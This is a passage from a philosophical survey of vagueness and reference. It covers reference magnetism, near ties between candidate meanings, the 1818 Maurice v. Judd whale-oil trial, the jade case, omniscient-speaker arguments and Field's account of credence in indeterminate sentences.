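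Lewis's remark that the terms of trade are vague suggests instead that nothing fixes an exact weight. If every weight from 0.9 to 1.1 is admissible, some make A win and others make B win, so the referent is unsettled. This is a version of the semantic-indecision view in which the weight is undecided.

Sud (2018), in *Vague Naturalness as Ersatz Metaphysical Vagueness*, shows that this view conflicts with the tempting principle that whenever exactly one candidate does best, the term *determinately* refers to it. Suppose that 0.9 and 1.1 are the only admissible weights. Exactly one candidate does best on each weight, so the principle implies that the term determinately refers to A or determinately refers to B. But the term does neither, because each weight gives a different winner. Sud therefore keeps only the weaker principle that a term refers to whichever candidate does best. If it is unsettled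 which candidate does best, the referent is unsettled too.

Fit and length may be unsettled as well as the weight. Sud points out that it can be vague which sentences count as part of what people accept. If one of the sentences that only B makes true doesn't count, B's fit falls to 96 and A wins at a weight of 1. As for length, Dorr and Hawthorne think Lewis's account leaves room for counting an "or" as a bigger loss of simplicity than an "and". If A's definition contains three uses of "or" and B's contains none, counting each "or" twice raises A's length to 13, and B wins at a weight of 1.

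So far, a term refers to the candidate with the highest score, however small its lead. That can seem too strict. If "same diamond" fits its two candidates equally well, and unbroken existence has a definition shorter by a single connective, the term refers to unbroken existence at any weight above zero. One could instead hold that a candidate is admissible if it is good enough, for example if it scores within one point of the leader. A and B then both remain admissible at every weight from 0.5 to 1.5.

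This rule also suits the indecision view, but for a different reason. Even if everyone knew that the weight was exactly 1.1, the referent would still be unsettled, because A's lead is too small to matter. An epistemicist who accepted the rule would need a brute fact to make one candidate the referent, just as they would in an exact tie.

Dorr and Hawthorne report a related suggestion that Lewis made about terms introduced by a theory. He suggested that when several things fill the role the theory gives a term, it is vague which of them the term refers to if they are sufficiently alike, and the term refers to nothing if they are sufficiently different.

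### When a change of use makes no difference

Semantic plasticity matters less for a term with a few strongly natural candidates than for "heap". Dorr and Hawthorne compare referring to a property with hitting a target. Some properties are like the bullseye, which people hit only if they use a word in exactly the right way. A very natural property is like a much larger region. They suggest that Descartes's phrase "quantity of motion" arguably refers to momentum, even though his laws of motion were badly wrong.

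The scoring rule gives the same result. With the weight fixed at 1.1 and the two definitions unchanged, A wins unless B makes at least three more sentences true than A does. Suppose also that usage could easily have raised or lowered B's advantage by one sentence, but not by more.

| B's advantage in fit | Referent | Could a small change in use have altered it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 sentences | A | no |
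| 1 sentence | A | no |
| 2 sentences | A | yes |
| 3 sentences | B | yes |
| 4 sentences | B | no |

Over most of the range, the referent stays the same when use changes, so on Williamson's account the choice between A and B would not be vague there. Close to the tie, adding or removing one sentence switches the referent. The switch can also be large. "Mass" could switch from one physical quantity to another, whereas the cut-off for "heap" moves by only a grain or two.

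Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that near ties should be improbable. If naturalness strongly favours one property as a word's referent, it would be a coincidence for usage to favour another almost, but not quite, strongly enough to outweigh it. That seems right for a word picked at random, but the examples in this debate are not random. People failed to distinguish mass from weight because the two nearly always agree at the Earth's surface, and for the same reason almost everything they said fitted both. In such cases we should expect the candidates to fit usage about equally well, and so to be nearly tied overall unless one is clearly more natural.

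In *Vagueness: It's only natural*, Cameron holds that every vague predicate, even an ordinary one, has a sharp cut-off because one of its candidate meanings is more natural than the others. This would answer the complaint that usage is too loose to draw an exact line, since naturalness would settle what usage leaves open. But it is hard to see why, as a meaning for "heap", having at least 100 grains should be more natural than having at least 101. *Vagueness, Language, and Ontology* describes two ways in which neither might be more natural. There may be no natural division anywhere that could serve as the cut-off for "heap". Or every number of grains may mark a natural division, and our linguistic habits may be too crude to settle on one of them.

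Cameron also explores the idea that it is indeterminate which meanings are most natural. He places this indeterminacy in the world, not in language.

### Is "natural" itself vague?

Sud thinks the indeterminacy can be in the word "natural". He starts from Williams's example of uranium. It can be vague whether a cluster of particles is uranium at a given moment, so "uranium" has many precise properties as candidate referents, which differ slightly in which clusters they include. But suppose that being uranium is perfectly natural, and that only one of the candidates is perfectly natural. Reference magnetism then seems to imply that the word refers to that one, and that speakers have left nothing undecided. Williams thought that in such a case either the world itself is vague or uranium has a sharp boundary. He called the second view "metaphysical brutalism" and thought it might be consistent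 with epistemicism.

Sud offers a way to avoid both. It may be settled that exactly one candidate is perfectly natural, but not which one. He compares this with the name "Kilimanjaro". It is settled that the name refers to the one mountain there, but not which chunk of rock that mountain is. In the same way, "uranium" can determinately refer to something perfectly natural and still be vague.

He explains how the vagueness could arise. Lewis introduced "natural" by describing what natural properties do, such as making the things that share them resemble one another. But resemblance is vague. Suppose being a person is a perfectly natural property, and Mary is a person. A series of 100 possible individuals runs from Bob 1, who is clearly a person, to Bob 100, who clearly is not and shares no other natural property with Mary. Mary resembles Bob 1 in a way that she does not resemble Bob 100. It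 is implausible that this resemblance stops at one exact point in the series, so it is vague whether she resembles Bob 50 in that way. Since "natural" gets its meaning from resemblance, it is vague too.

Dorr and Hawthorne give examples in which the candidates for being natural are more clearly tied. In topology, a branch of mathematics, a region is open if it contains none of its boundary and closed if it contains all of it. Mathematicians can take either notion as basic and use it to define the other. The idea that one of the two is perfectly natural is appealing, but insisting that there is a right answer about which would be embarrassing. If "perfectly natural" is vague, one can say that exactly one of them is perfectly natural and that it is indefinite which.

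A critic might reply that naturalness is itself a deep feature of the world, so the word "natural" should refer to it precisely. Sud answers that this only repeats the argument about uranium. Suppose that N1 and N2 are two precise standards of naturalness, and that each counts as natural when judged by itself. Then N1 is the best referent for "natural" if we judge by N1, and N2 is the best if we judge by N2. Naturalness cannot break this tie until something settles which standard to use.

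The weight in the scoring rule could raise the same difficulty. If a weight of 0.9 favours one meaning of "refers" and a weight of 1.1 favours another, we would already need the correct weight to choose between those meanings on the basis of usage and naturalness. We therefore couldn't use the meaning of "refers" to determine the correct weight.

Another worry is that a little vagueness in "natural" would lead to a great deal. Dorr and Hawthorne develop this worry from an argument by the philosopher Theodore Sider. If naturalness is not itself perfectly natural, its simplest definition may be a long list of all the natural properties. Naturalness would then be extremely unnatural, and the word "natural" would be "horribly vague". They reply that every way of making "bird" or "alive" precise is probably very unnatural as well, yet biologists use both words successfully.

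A vague standard of naturalness can still settle many questions. Quadding has a longer definition than adding by any reasonable measure of length, so "plus" refers to addition. Naturalness fails to break a tie only when reasonable measures of it rank the candidates differently.

An epistemicist can say that there is a hidden fact about which candidate for "uranium" is perfectly natural. Sud mentions two difficulties for this reply. The epistemicist has to explain why nobody could discover the fact, and has to accept that a tiny physical difference could decide whether something has one of the most fundamental properties there are. This is harder to accept for uranium than for heaps, because nobody expects much to depend on whether something is a heap.

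### Whether it is settled that the candidates tie

In the example with a weight of 1.1, A leads B by 0.2 points. If any candidate within one point of the leader is good enough, the referent is unsettled, but if a candidate must be within a tenth of a point, the term refers to A. The word "enough" doesn't seem to settle which tolerance is right, so it may be unsettled whether the referent is unsettled, which is a case of higher-order vagueness.

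It can also arise when the highest score wins. Suppose the admissible weights run from 1.05 to 1.2 on one definition of "admissible" and from 0.9 to 1.2 on another. A wins at every weight in the narrower range and so is determinately the referent on that definition, but B wins at some weights in the wider range. If nothing settles which range is correct, it is unsettled whether the term determinately refers to A.

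Sud notes that doubt about whether several candidates are jointly best does not always have this effect. If the admissible weights again run from 0.9 to 1.1, A and B tie at a weight of exactly 1, and one of them leads at every other weight. It is therefore unsettled whether they tie. But the referent is unsettled either way, and the fact that it is unsettled may itself be fully settled.

Epistemicists who treat exact ties as unsettled have a version of this problem. On their view, there is no fact about which candidate the term refers to if the true weight is exactly 1, but if it is 1.001, A leads by 0.002 points and is the hidden referent. No one could tell these situations apart, so these epistemicists cannot know whether there is a hidden fact. They can reply that exact ties are very rare when the candidates differ in fit and length, because only one weight produces a tie. But candidates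 that have the same fit and length, as the two square roots of −1 seem to, tie at every weight.

### Whales in a New York court

In some cases, people later chose one of a term's candidate referents, which raises the question of whether they discovered what the term had meant all along.

A New York jury faced such a choice in December 1818, when it had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. State law required the inspection of all fish oil traded in New York (Burnett, 2009). Samuel Judd, a shopkeeper who knew some comparative anatomy, had refused to let the inspector, James Maurice, examine his sperm-whale oil.

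Maurice's lawyers relied on ordinary usage and, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, also cited scripture. Lateral's *When Whales Were Fish* reports that one of them told the court that the law did not depend on the "refined and learned opinions of naturalists". The other, William Sampson, later published an account of the trial, *Is a whale a fish?* (1819). Judd's side called Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice.

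The scoring rule can represent the dispute. Let A be the property that naturalists had in mind and B the property of being a sea creature. Suppose B makes two more accepted sentences true than A does, "whales are fish" and "whale oil is fish oil", but has a longer definition. With the earlier numbers, "fish" referred to A if the weight was above 1 and to B if it was below 1.

On the discovery reading, "fish" had referred to A all along, so people who called whales fish were wrong and scientists corrected them. LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, describes this as the established view, though he rejects it. The view usually relies on the causal theory of reference, which holds that later speakers inherit a word's referent through a chain going back to the word's introduction. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, explains that this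 allows reference to stay the same while people's beliefs change. Mitchill and an earlier sailor could then disagree about whales rather than just use "fish" for different things.

The causal theory does not by itself determine whether a term refers to A or B, though this account of scientific progress is attractive. Raatikainen discusses the objection that any sample belongs to many kinds. A Siberian tiger is also a tiger, a feline and a mammal. LaPorte, who accepts a form of the causal theory, thinks that people who introduce a word can solve the problem by saying what sort of kind they mean. The naturalist who named *Tyrannosaurus rex* said that he was naming the species of a particular fossil, so the name could not refer to dinosaurs in general. Probably no one ever specified what sort of kind "fish" names.

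It is also unclear whether A is much more natural. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* says that fish are not a fully respectable scientific group. Many biologists now want a group to include all the descendants of a common ancestor, and the smallest such group that contains every fish also contains whales and humans.

LaPorte favours the decision reading. Investigation often reveals several plausible candidates that the people who introduced a word could not have anticipated, and scientists then refine its use. On his view, "Whales are mammals, not fish" became true because scientists gave "fish" a more precise meaning. They may have had excellent reasons, since grouping animals by anatomy is more useful in biology than grouping them by where they live. But we cannot infer from those reasons that "fish" already had that meaning.

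The trial is weaker evidence for either reading than it first appears. By 1818, naturalists and ordinary speakers already used "fish" differently, and List and colleagues classify the case as ambiguity. The jury had to decide which usage applied in a law about oil, and it could do so without settling what "fish" had meant before the two usages separated.

### Two minerals called jade

The history of "jade" is a better test, because people made the opposite choice. The Chinese had been using their word for jade for the mineral nephrite when they encountered jadeite, which resembled it. Metapsychology's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, another review of LaPorte's book, compares their position with Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid that looks like water has a different chemical structure. Putnam held that this liquid is not water. By the same reasoning,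 the Chinese should have refused to call jadeite "jade". But after a period of debate, they extended the word to cover it. The review concludes, with LaPorte, that neither choice would have been a mistake.

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds no consistent policy behind such naming choices. "Topaz" originally named a yellow stone, and people extended it to blue stones of the same mineral. Rubies and sapphires are also the same mineral, but nobody calls a blue sapphire a ruby. Experts persuaded the public to stop calling whales fish, but did not try to change how people used "jade".

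A defender of the discovery reading can accept that "jade" changed its meaning and deny that "fish" did. Before jadeite arrived, everything people said about jade fitted "nephrite" and "nephrite or jadeite" equally well, and the second is less natural only because it adds a disjunction. So a reference magnetist should say that "jade" originally referred to nephrite alone and that the Chinese later gave it a new meaning. This helps explain why the two cases differ, but it assumes that the relevant naturalness depends on mineral structure. People who carved and traded jade may have cared more about its look and toughness, which the two minerals largely share.

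In *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, Longy argues that the standard accounts of "jade", including LaPorte's, do not work. The word had all the features of a natural-kind term until the 1860s, but it now applies to two chemical kinds. Longy proposes distinguishing scientific natural kinds from common ones. If a word can refer to either sort of kind, a mineral and a more familiar sort of stone may have been almost equally good candidates for what "jade" referred to.

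The decision reading fits the indecision view most easily, because on that view the choice created a new fact. But an epistemicist can also accept that people made a decision. Perhaps "jade" had always covered both minerals, and the Chinese happened to choose the meaning it already had. Or perhaps it had covered only nephrite, and they changed its meaning without knowing. Either way, the later choice doesn't show what the word referred to before. The discovery reading conflicts with both views in these cases, because it says the word already had a referent and people discovered it by investigating.

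Some philosophers, called temporal externalists, think that later events can help determine what a word referred to earlier. Choosing one referent would then settle what the word referred to in the past as well as what it refers to from now on. On this view, the jurors of 1818 could have been wrong to count whales as fish partly because of how people came to use the word "fish" after the jurors had died.

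## What would a speaker who knew all the other facts say?

Learning more about whales did not settle what "fish" had meant before the trial of 1818. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that some uncertainty would remain however much we learned. In his 1902 dictionary entry for "vague", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he traced this uncertainty to the speaker's unsettled habits of language rather than to anyone's ignorance. One way to test this idea is to imagine a speaker who knows every fact except, perhaps, the disputed ones about reference.

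Suppose a pile of 10,000 grains loses one grain at a time, and at each stage someone asks a cooperative, omniscient speaker, "Is this a heap?" She says "yes" at first but not when a single grain is left, so at some pile she says "yes" for the last time. Her stopping point alone is little evidence of a hidden boundary, because ordinary people also have to stop somewhere, and they stop at different places on different days. Williamson argues that if several omniscient speakers would all stop at the same pile, they seem to have found a boundary that the rest of us cannot detect.

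### Why they might all stop together

Dorr (2005) sets out a simplified form of the argument in *Williamson on Epistemicism*. Someone points to a borderline pile and tells each speaker to say "yes" if and only if it is a heap. If they all follow the instruction, either all of them say "yes" or none does, depending on whether the pile is a heap. The same holds at every stage, so they all stop saying "yes" together.

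Dorr replies that a supervaluationist doesn't have to accept that they all follow the instruction. Suppose the pile has 100 grains and nothing settles whether a heap needs 100 grains or 101. Ann says "yes" and Ben stays silent.

| | A heap needs 100 grains | A heap needs 101 grains |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says "yes" | she follows the instruction | she breaks it |
| Ben stays silent | he breaks it | he follows it |

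Suppose Ann and Ben are each told to say "yes" exactly when a pile is a heap, and for a borderline pile one says "yes" and the other doesn't. On each way of making "heap" precise, exactly one of them has obeyed, but nothing settles which. Since neither response determinately carries out the instruction, we have no reason to expect every speaker who is willing to follow it to respond the same way. We could define a "cooperative" speaker as one who says "yes" exactly when the pile is a heap. Cooperative speakers would then agree by definition, but it would be unsettled whether Ann or Ben was cooperative.

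Williamson's own version allows for this freedom. *God's silence* (Paganini 2010) reports that his speakers have some discretion in borderline cases and all use it conservatively, so in effect they say "yes" only when they must call the pile a heap. Dorr thinks this makes no important difference, presumably because it is also vague when a speaker must call something a heap. If that were not vague, the speakers would all stop at the same point, but that point would be the line between determinate heaps and borderline ones. Supervaluationists whose definition of "supertrue" is exact already have such a line. Sorensen (2005) counts this against them in *Knowledge and Vagueness* because he thinks sharp thresholds of any kind were what originally bothered philosophers. The argument therefore has force against supervaluationists who deny that "determinately" is vague, but it doesn't establish a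 hidden line between heaps and everything else.

### What an omniscient being knows

Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, asks how a supervaluationist should define omniscience and what they should expect an omniscient speaker to say about a sorites series. According to Paganini, Hawthorne defines an omniscient being as one that believes and knows exactly what is determinately so. If Annie is a borderline case of a tall woman, God believes neither that she is tall nor that she is not. But if she is determinately a borderline case, God knows that she is one.

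Turner (2014), in *Scrying an Indeterminate World*, discusses an argument that challenges this definition. Suppose Annie is a borderline case of tallness. Either she is tall or she is not, and an ideal reasoner with enough basic information could work out which. So the reasoner could find the answer even though Annie is a borderline case. David Chalmers avoids this conclusion by claiming only that an ideal reasoner could work out every *determinate* truth. Turner objects that this restriction is reasonable only if every truth is determinate, because otherwise the reasoner would miss some truths.

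Roberts's supervaluationism without gaps has this problem. On every precisification, either "Annie is tall" or "Annie is not tall" is true without being determinately true, so Hawthorne's God fails to know a truth. A defender of Roberts's view would do better to say that an omniscient being knows *every* truth. It would then be unsettled whether God knows that Annie is tall or knows that she is not.

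Paganini reports that Hawthorne proposes a rule called Tracking, which states that, determinately, God says "yes" if and only if the woman in question is tall. Hawthorne reasons that it would be uncooperative of God to say "yes" of a woman who was not tall, or not to say it of one who was. So when it is indeterminate whether a woman is tall, it must also be indeterminate whether God has said "yes". As the women get shorter, God's "yes" gradually turns into a sound that is definitely not "yes". There is no exact point at which God stops saying "yes", so the test reveals no boundary.

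Dorr's notes raise a difficulty for any speaker who mumbles. Suppose God mumbles when asked whether a woman who is 1.70 metres tall counts as "tall". One admissible way of making our language precise counts the mumble as a "yes" and puts the cut-off for "tall" at 1.75 metres. On that precisification, God has said "yes" of a woman who is not tall. God's answers would determinately track who is tall only if a penumbral connection tied "says 'yes'" to "tall", and English doesn't seem to contain one.

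### Can such a speaker cooperate?

Paganini thinks that God should not follow Tracking. God knows that Annie is a borderline case, and the most informative answer is to say so. That answer is definitely not "yes", or even a mumbled "yes", so God cooperates without doing what Tracking requires.

A better rule might have God say "yes" when a woman is definitely tall and "borderline" when she is definitely a borderline case. Further answers could cover borderline cases of "borderline", and so on without end. But Paganini argues that these rules still leave out some women in the series. If every woman fell definitely into one of the categories, there would be a sharp boundary between categories, which supervaluationists want to avoid. So there must be a woman, whom Paganini calls Mary, for whom none of these descriptions is supertrue.

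We might want God to stay silent about Mary, so that we could infer from the silence what sort of case she is. But a rule for this would have to describe the cases in which God stays silent, and no such description is supertrue. Paganini concludes that if supervaluationism is correct, God cannot cooperate through the whole series. What God would say is therefore not evidence for or against supervaluationism. Supervaluationists must still accept that they cannot fully express the lack of boundaries their theory is about.

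This conclusion depends on restricting God to answers about whether "tall" applies. Otherwise, God could say that Mary is 1.71 metres tall, which is determinately true and probably more useful to the questioner. Paganini's argument is better evidence that no set of rules stated in terms of "tall" and "definitely" could cover the whole series.

### Hesitation without ignorance

In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr (2003) explains why a fully informed speaker might avoid both "yes" and "no". We hesitate to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy because we don't know. We also hesitate to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", but Dorr thinks someone who knew all the relevant facts would still hesitate.

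He illustrates this with two partners who search a jungle for fruit trees. When one finds a tree, she can only hoot or yelp. Her partner takes a hoot as a sign of more fruit and a yelp as a sign of less, but his expectations don't jump at any exact number. Even though she can count the fruit perfectly, either noise may mislead him about a tree with a medium-sized crop.

Now suppose he can see that she has found a tree, but not how much fruit it has. She can then stay silent about the difficult trees. Once he expects this, he will take a hoot or a yelp to mean that the tree is not difficult, so either call would mislead him even more about a tree with 65 fruit. She therefore has a good reason to stay silent about that tree, although she knows exactly how many fruit it has.

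The same thing can happen with the glass. Suppose a questioner who cannot see it thinks each tenth of the scale is equally likely, so the chance that it is between 60% and 70% full is 10%. Speakers always answer "yes" to "Is it pretty full?" above that range and "no" below it. Within the range, they say "yes" and "no" a fifth of the time each, and otherwise "sort of". The questioner should lower the 10% to 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or about 6%, after hearing "yes", and to 0.02 ÷ 0.62, or about 3%, after hearing "no". If the glass is in fact in that range, either answer makes the truth seem less likely, while "sort of" reveals the right range.

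"I don't know" would also mislead the questioner by suggesting that the speaker cannot see the glass properly. Dorr contrasts this case with the question "Is the glass at least 65% full?" A speaker who can see only that the glass is between 60% and 70% full should answer that she doesn't know.

An answer can be misleading without any indeterminacy. If a glass contains a few drops of water, a bare "yes" to "Is there water in the glass?" would be misleading but true. According to Dorr, this is because the conventions of English permit "yes" here and forbid "no". With the two-thirds-full glass, the conventions treat the two answers alike. He proposes that a sentence is determinately true when the conventions permit it and forbid its negation, and indeterminate when neither it nor its negation is determinately true.

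An epistemicist can use the example of the few drops of water against Dorr. If "yes" can be true but misleading, so can "I don't know". The questioner might wrongly infer that the speaker has poor eyesight, when she just doesn't know where the cut-off for "pretty full" is. Dorr's account of why people hedge is therefore compatible with a hidden cut-off, and he needs a separate argument against the epistemicist's claim that speakers don't know where it is.

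That argument begins with the law of excluded middle, which implies that the glass is either pretty full or not. Most philosophers also assume that if something is indeterminate, nobody knows it. Together, these imply that either the glass is pretty full and nobody knows it, or it is not and nobody knows that. Similarly, everyone has a mass to the nearest gram, but no weighing could reveal it. Dorr thinks people find epistemicism incredible because of such claims, and that calling the sentences indeterminate does not make them easier to believe.

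He therefore gives up the assumption about knowledge. On his view, it can be indeterminate whether a person knows that the glass is pretty full. Suppose "pretty full" could mean at least 60% full or at least 75% full. Someone who sees that the glass is between 60% and 70% full knows that it is pretty full on the first precisification and knows that it is not on the second. If the cut-off could also be 65%, she can't see well enough to know whether the glass is pretty full on that precisification, but an omniscient speaker would know the answer on every one.

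Many philosophers would reply that they can tell by introspection that they have no belief either way. Dorr suggests they may be misdescribing what they find. If asked whether he thought the glass was pretty full, he might answer, "I do and I don't."

His argument also needs "the glass is pretty full or it is not" to be true, although sentences of this kind often sound wrong. Dorr says that "the star is red or orange" sounds wrong of a borderline star because listeners will want to know which it is, and the speaker has no straightforward answer. The same remark sounds fine from a scientist who has examined an alien's eyes and inferred that its sun must be red or orange, since she can say "I don't know" if asked which. An omniscient speaker couldn't give that answer about a borderline star.

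MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, suggests instead that the speaker hesitates because she hasn't decided how to use the word. Suppose everyone at a table knows the diameter of a middling apple. MacFarlane finds it natural to say "I can't decide whether to count it as large" but odd to say "I can't tell whether it is large" or "it might be large". If the question is whether the apple is as large as a baseball whose exact size nobody knows, "can't tell" sounds right and "can't decide" sounds odd. A speaker who knew all the other facts could answer the question about the baseball, but she would still have to decide whether to count the apple as large.

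Sorensen, by contrast, thinks that if ten is clearly a borderline case of a small number, we can properly say that it might or might not be small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise denies that speakers have discretion to classify borderline cases either way. A teacher who calls Martha a woman and then learns that she is a borderline case will withdraw the remark, but he would not withdraw a spelling on learning that another was also allowed. MacFarlane's account works best for words such as "large", which people routinely adjust to their purposes.

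### Could a better mind find the line?

If a vague word has a threshold that we can't know, others may be able to know it. Sorensen points out that different kinds of knower need different margins for error. Williamson's theory therefore doesn't rule out that extinct relatives of humans, with different mental abilities, knew the thresholds of some words that are vague to us.

In the imaginary language with 1,000 speakers, someone who knew every speaker's switching point could not calculate the cut-off for "heap" unless she also knew that it was the average and not, say, the median. If she knew both and could calculate reliably, her belief would be safe, because if the cut-off had been different, her answer would have been too. So a speaker who knew all the other facts could tell us where the cut-off is if those facts included the rule by which use determines meaning.

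A speaker could also know a word's boundary by having set it. *Epistemicism, vagueness and theism* (Pruss, 2011) suggests that a God who thinks with perfect precision could have given human words their exact meanings, either one by one or through general rules. Pruss finds the idea attractive but does not endorse epistemicism. A commenter on the post objects that God might have made "heap" apply to more than 30 grains on Earth and to more than 40 on an otherwise identical planet. If people from the two planets argued over a pile of 35 grains, they would seem to disagree, but on this theory they would mean different things by "heap". Pruss replies that meaning may not depend only on use, or that a shared human nature might give both communities the same meaning.

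Sorensen has proposed a version of epistemicism on which nobody could find the line where a vague word stops applying. Jago (2013), in *The Problem with Truthmaker-Gap Epistemicism*, explains it with the word "noonish". On this view, it is still noonish at some nanosecond after noon and not at the next, but nothing in the world makes this so. Even a superior mind could only form a correct belief about that nanosecond by a lucky guess.

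Jago argues that this view rules out borderline cases of "borderline", although Sorensen accepts that there are such cases. On this view, an ordinary factual truth is determinate if something in the world makes it true. Jago argues that Sorensen must also hold that it is always determinate whether such a thing exists and whether it makes the sentence true. Every determinate truth would then be determinately determinate, and there could be no borderline cases between the determinate and the indeterminate.

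### Two candidates instead of a long series

Suppose someone asks an omniscient physicist whether the probe described earlier has a mass of 1 kilogram, in Newton's sense of "mass". There is no long series of questions to go through, so she doesn't have to choose where to stop saying "yes" or let her answers gradually become less definite. If both quantities are clearly candidates, Paganini's difficulty about Mary also disappears. The physicist can say "yes" to whatever is true of both quantities, "no" to whatever is false of both, and "it depends which quantity you mean" to everything else. The difficulty returns only if it is unclear whether both quantities are candidates, as it can be in a near tie.

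Williamson's argument about agreement still works, because it requires only one question. We could tell several physicists to say "yes" if and only if the probe's mass is 1 kilogram, and infer that if they all obey, they all respond alike. Dorr can still reply that if one physicist says "yes" and another stays silent, exactly one of them has obeyed, but nothing settles which.

Dorr's explanation of hesitation also applies to the rebuilt diamond. If the owner asks whether it is the same diamond, "yes" suggests that nothing happened to it and "no" suggests that someone stole it, so a cooperative speaker would describe what the machine did. But she can't rely on an established practice of hedging, as people can with glasses of water, because nobody has had to talk about rebuilt diamonds before. Dorr could reply that if no convention favours either answer, the two are still on a par, so the sentence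 is indeterminate by his definition.

One of Dorr's examples shows the difference between indeterminacy and ordinary ignorance. "Princeton" can refer to a borough in New Jersey or to the borough together with Princeton Township. Suppose a man knows that exactly one of these is a municipality but not which one. He knows enough to say that it is indeterminate whether Princeton is a municipality, but he determinately does not know that it is. If he learned which one was a municipality, he would no longer be ignorant about either place, but the reference of "Princeton" would be as unsettled as before.

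A superior mind could calculate a hidden referent in a near tie, but not in an exact one. In the near tie between candidates A and B, a mind that knew the correct weight was exactly 1.1 could calculate that A led by 0.2 points and was therefore the referent. In an exact tie, neither candidate leads. If "mass" still referred to proper mass here and to relativistic mass on a distant planet with identical physics books, any calculation from the non-semantic facts would give the same answer for both planets and would be wrong about at least one. To know the referent, a mind would need some direct access to facts about meaning, or it would need to have fixed those facts itself, like the God in Pruss's proposal. On the indecision view, there is no such fact to know, so the physicist who says "it depends which quantity you mean" has left nothing out.

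## How confident should a speaker be when the reference may be unsettled?

A speaker who avoids both "yes" and "no", for the reasons Dorr gives, may still have to say how confident she is in each answer. Learning that a case is borderline should usually lower her confidence, as it did for the teacher who had called Martha a woman. Philosophers disagree about how much it should fall.

Suppose the owner of the rebuilt diamond knows exactly what the machine did, and the two candidates for "same diamond" fit equally well. If she thinks the term refers to one of them anyway, she can treat the question like a coin that has landed out of sight, with credence 0.5 in "yes" and 0.5 in "no". The laws of probability would also allow 0.7 and 0.3, since those add up to 1, but the tie gives her no reason to favor either answer.

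Field thinks that if she is certain that nothing settles the question, her credence in each answer should be 0, or close to it. She should still be certain that the diamond either is the same one or is not.

### Why both answers can get 0

Field's proposal in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* starts from the idea that it is misguided to speculate about a question with no determinate answer. Dietz, who objects to the proposal, describes the puzzle behind it. If it is indefinite whether Alfred is bald, there seems to be no point in thinking about whether he is. But by the law of excluded middle he is either bald or not, so it sounds as though there is something to think about.

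Field keeps classical logic and gives up the ordinary laws of probability for credences in unsettled sentences. His rule is:

*credence in A = P(determinately A)*

Here P is a function that does obey the ordinary laws. Field treats it as a device for calculating credences, not as a description of anything in a person's mind.

The owner is certain that the diamond is neither determinately the same nor determinately different. P therefore assigns 0 to "it is determinately the same" and to "it is determinately different", so her credence in each answer is 0. Her credence in "It is the same diamond or it is not" is 1, because that sentence is true on both candidates and therefore determinately true.

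The numbers are less extreme if she doesn't yet know what happened. Suppose the probability is 0.3 that the diamond never left its pedestal, 0.2 that a thief swapped it for a fake, and 0.5 that the machine took it apart and rebuilt it.

| | Splitting the unsettled case evenly | Field's rule |
|---|---|---|
| It is the same diamond | 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.3 |
| It is not the same diamond | 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 | 0.2 |
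| It is the same or it is not | 1 | 1 |

Under Field's rule, the first two credences add up to 0.5, and the missing 0.5 is the probability that the question is unsettled. Field holds that to regard a sentence as indeterminate is to have credences in it and its negation that add up to less than 1. If the owner learned that nobody had switched the machine on, both columns would change to 0.6 and 0.4, because only ordinary ignorance would remain.

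This is the account of indeterminacy Field wanted, one that does not depend on a theory of reference. He compares indeterminacy with objective chance. Nobody seems able to define chance in other terms, but we understand it through its connection with how strongly we expect things to happen.

Field applies the rule to an exact tie, using an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A community splits off from other English speakers before anyone develops the theory of complex numbers. It later develops the theory independently and uses a slash and a backslash as names for the two square roots of −1. Field thinks that if we added those names to our own language, our credence that slash is *i* should be 0, and so should our credence that backslash is *i*. Our credence that one or the other is *i* should be 1.

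Such credences can affect what people do. For example, the usual axioms of set theory don't settle how many real numbers there are. A mathematician whose credences in a proposed answer and its negation add up to 1 may look for evidence about which is right. A mathematician who follows Field will think that talk of evidence is misguided and that each possibility is worth developing.

Oddly, the rule always gives "it is the same diamond" and "it is determinately the same diamond" the same credence, although the second sentence claims more. Field answers that the difference shows up in their negations. The owner's credence in "it is not the same diamond" is 0, but her credence in "it is not determinately the same diamond" is 1.

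### A bet on the diamond

Suppose a bookmaker sells two tickets. The "same" ticket pays 100 if the rebuilt diamond is the same diamond, and the "different" ticket pays 100 if it is not. If a ticket's fair price is 100 times its owner's credence that it will pay, the prices are as follows.

| | Even credences | Field's credences |
|---|---|---|
| "Same" ticket | 50 | 0 |
| "Different" ticket | 50 | 0 |
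| Both tickets, sold as a pair | 100 | 100 |

The pair is worth 100 in both columns because the owner is certain that one of the tickets wins.

Critics can object that Field's prices are incoherent, because each ticket is priced at 0 but the pair at 100. If the owner thinks 0 is a fair price for both buying and selling a ticket, she should be glad to sell each for 1. She would then collect 2 and owe 100, losing 98 whichever ticket won. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many think only incoherent credences expose a person to one.

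She could protect herself by setting different prices for buying and selling. Field mentions that we could represent a degree of belief as an interval, from the credence in a sentence to 1 minus the credence in its negation. For "it is the same diamond", the interval runs from 0 to 1. If she buys only at the bottom and sells only at the top, nobody can guarantee her a loss. But she will miss guaranteed gains. If she were offered each ticket separately for 1, she would refuse both, although together they would cost 2 and pay 100.

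A more basic reply on Field's behalf is that such bets cannot be settled. Looking at a coin settles a bet on it, but examining the stone or people's usage will not show which ticket has won. Field himself mentions betting only in passing. It makes sense to wonder whether one has won a bet, so if unsettled sentences had ordinary probabilities that guided our bets, it would seem to make sense to speculate about whether those sentences are true. He avoids this conclusion by denying that they have such probabilities.

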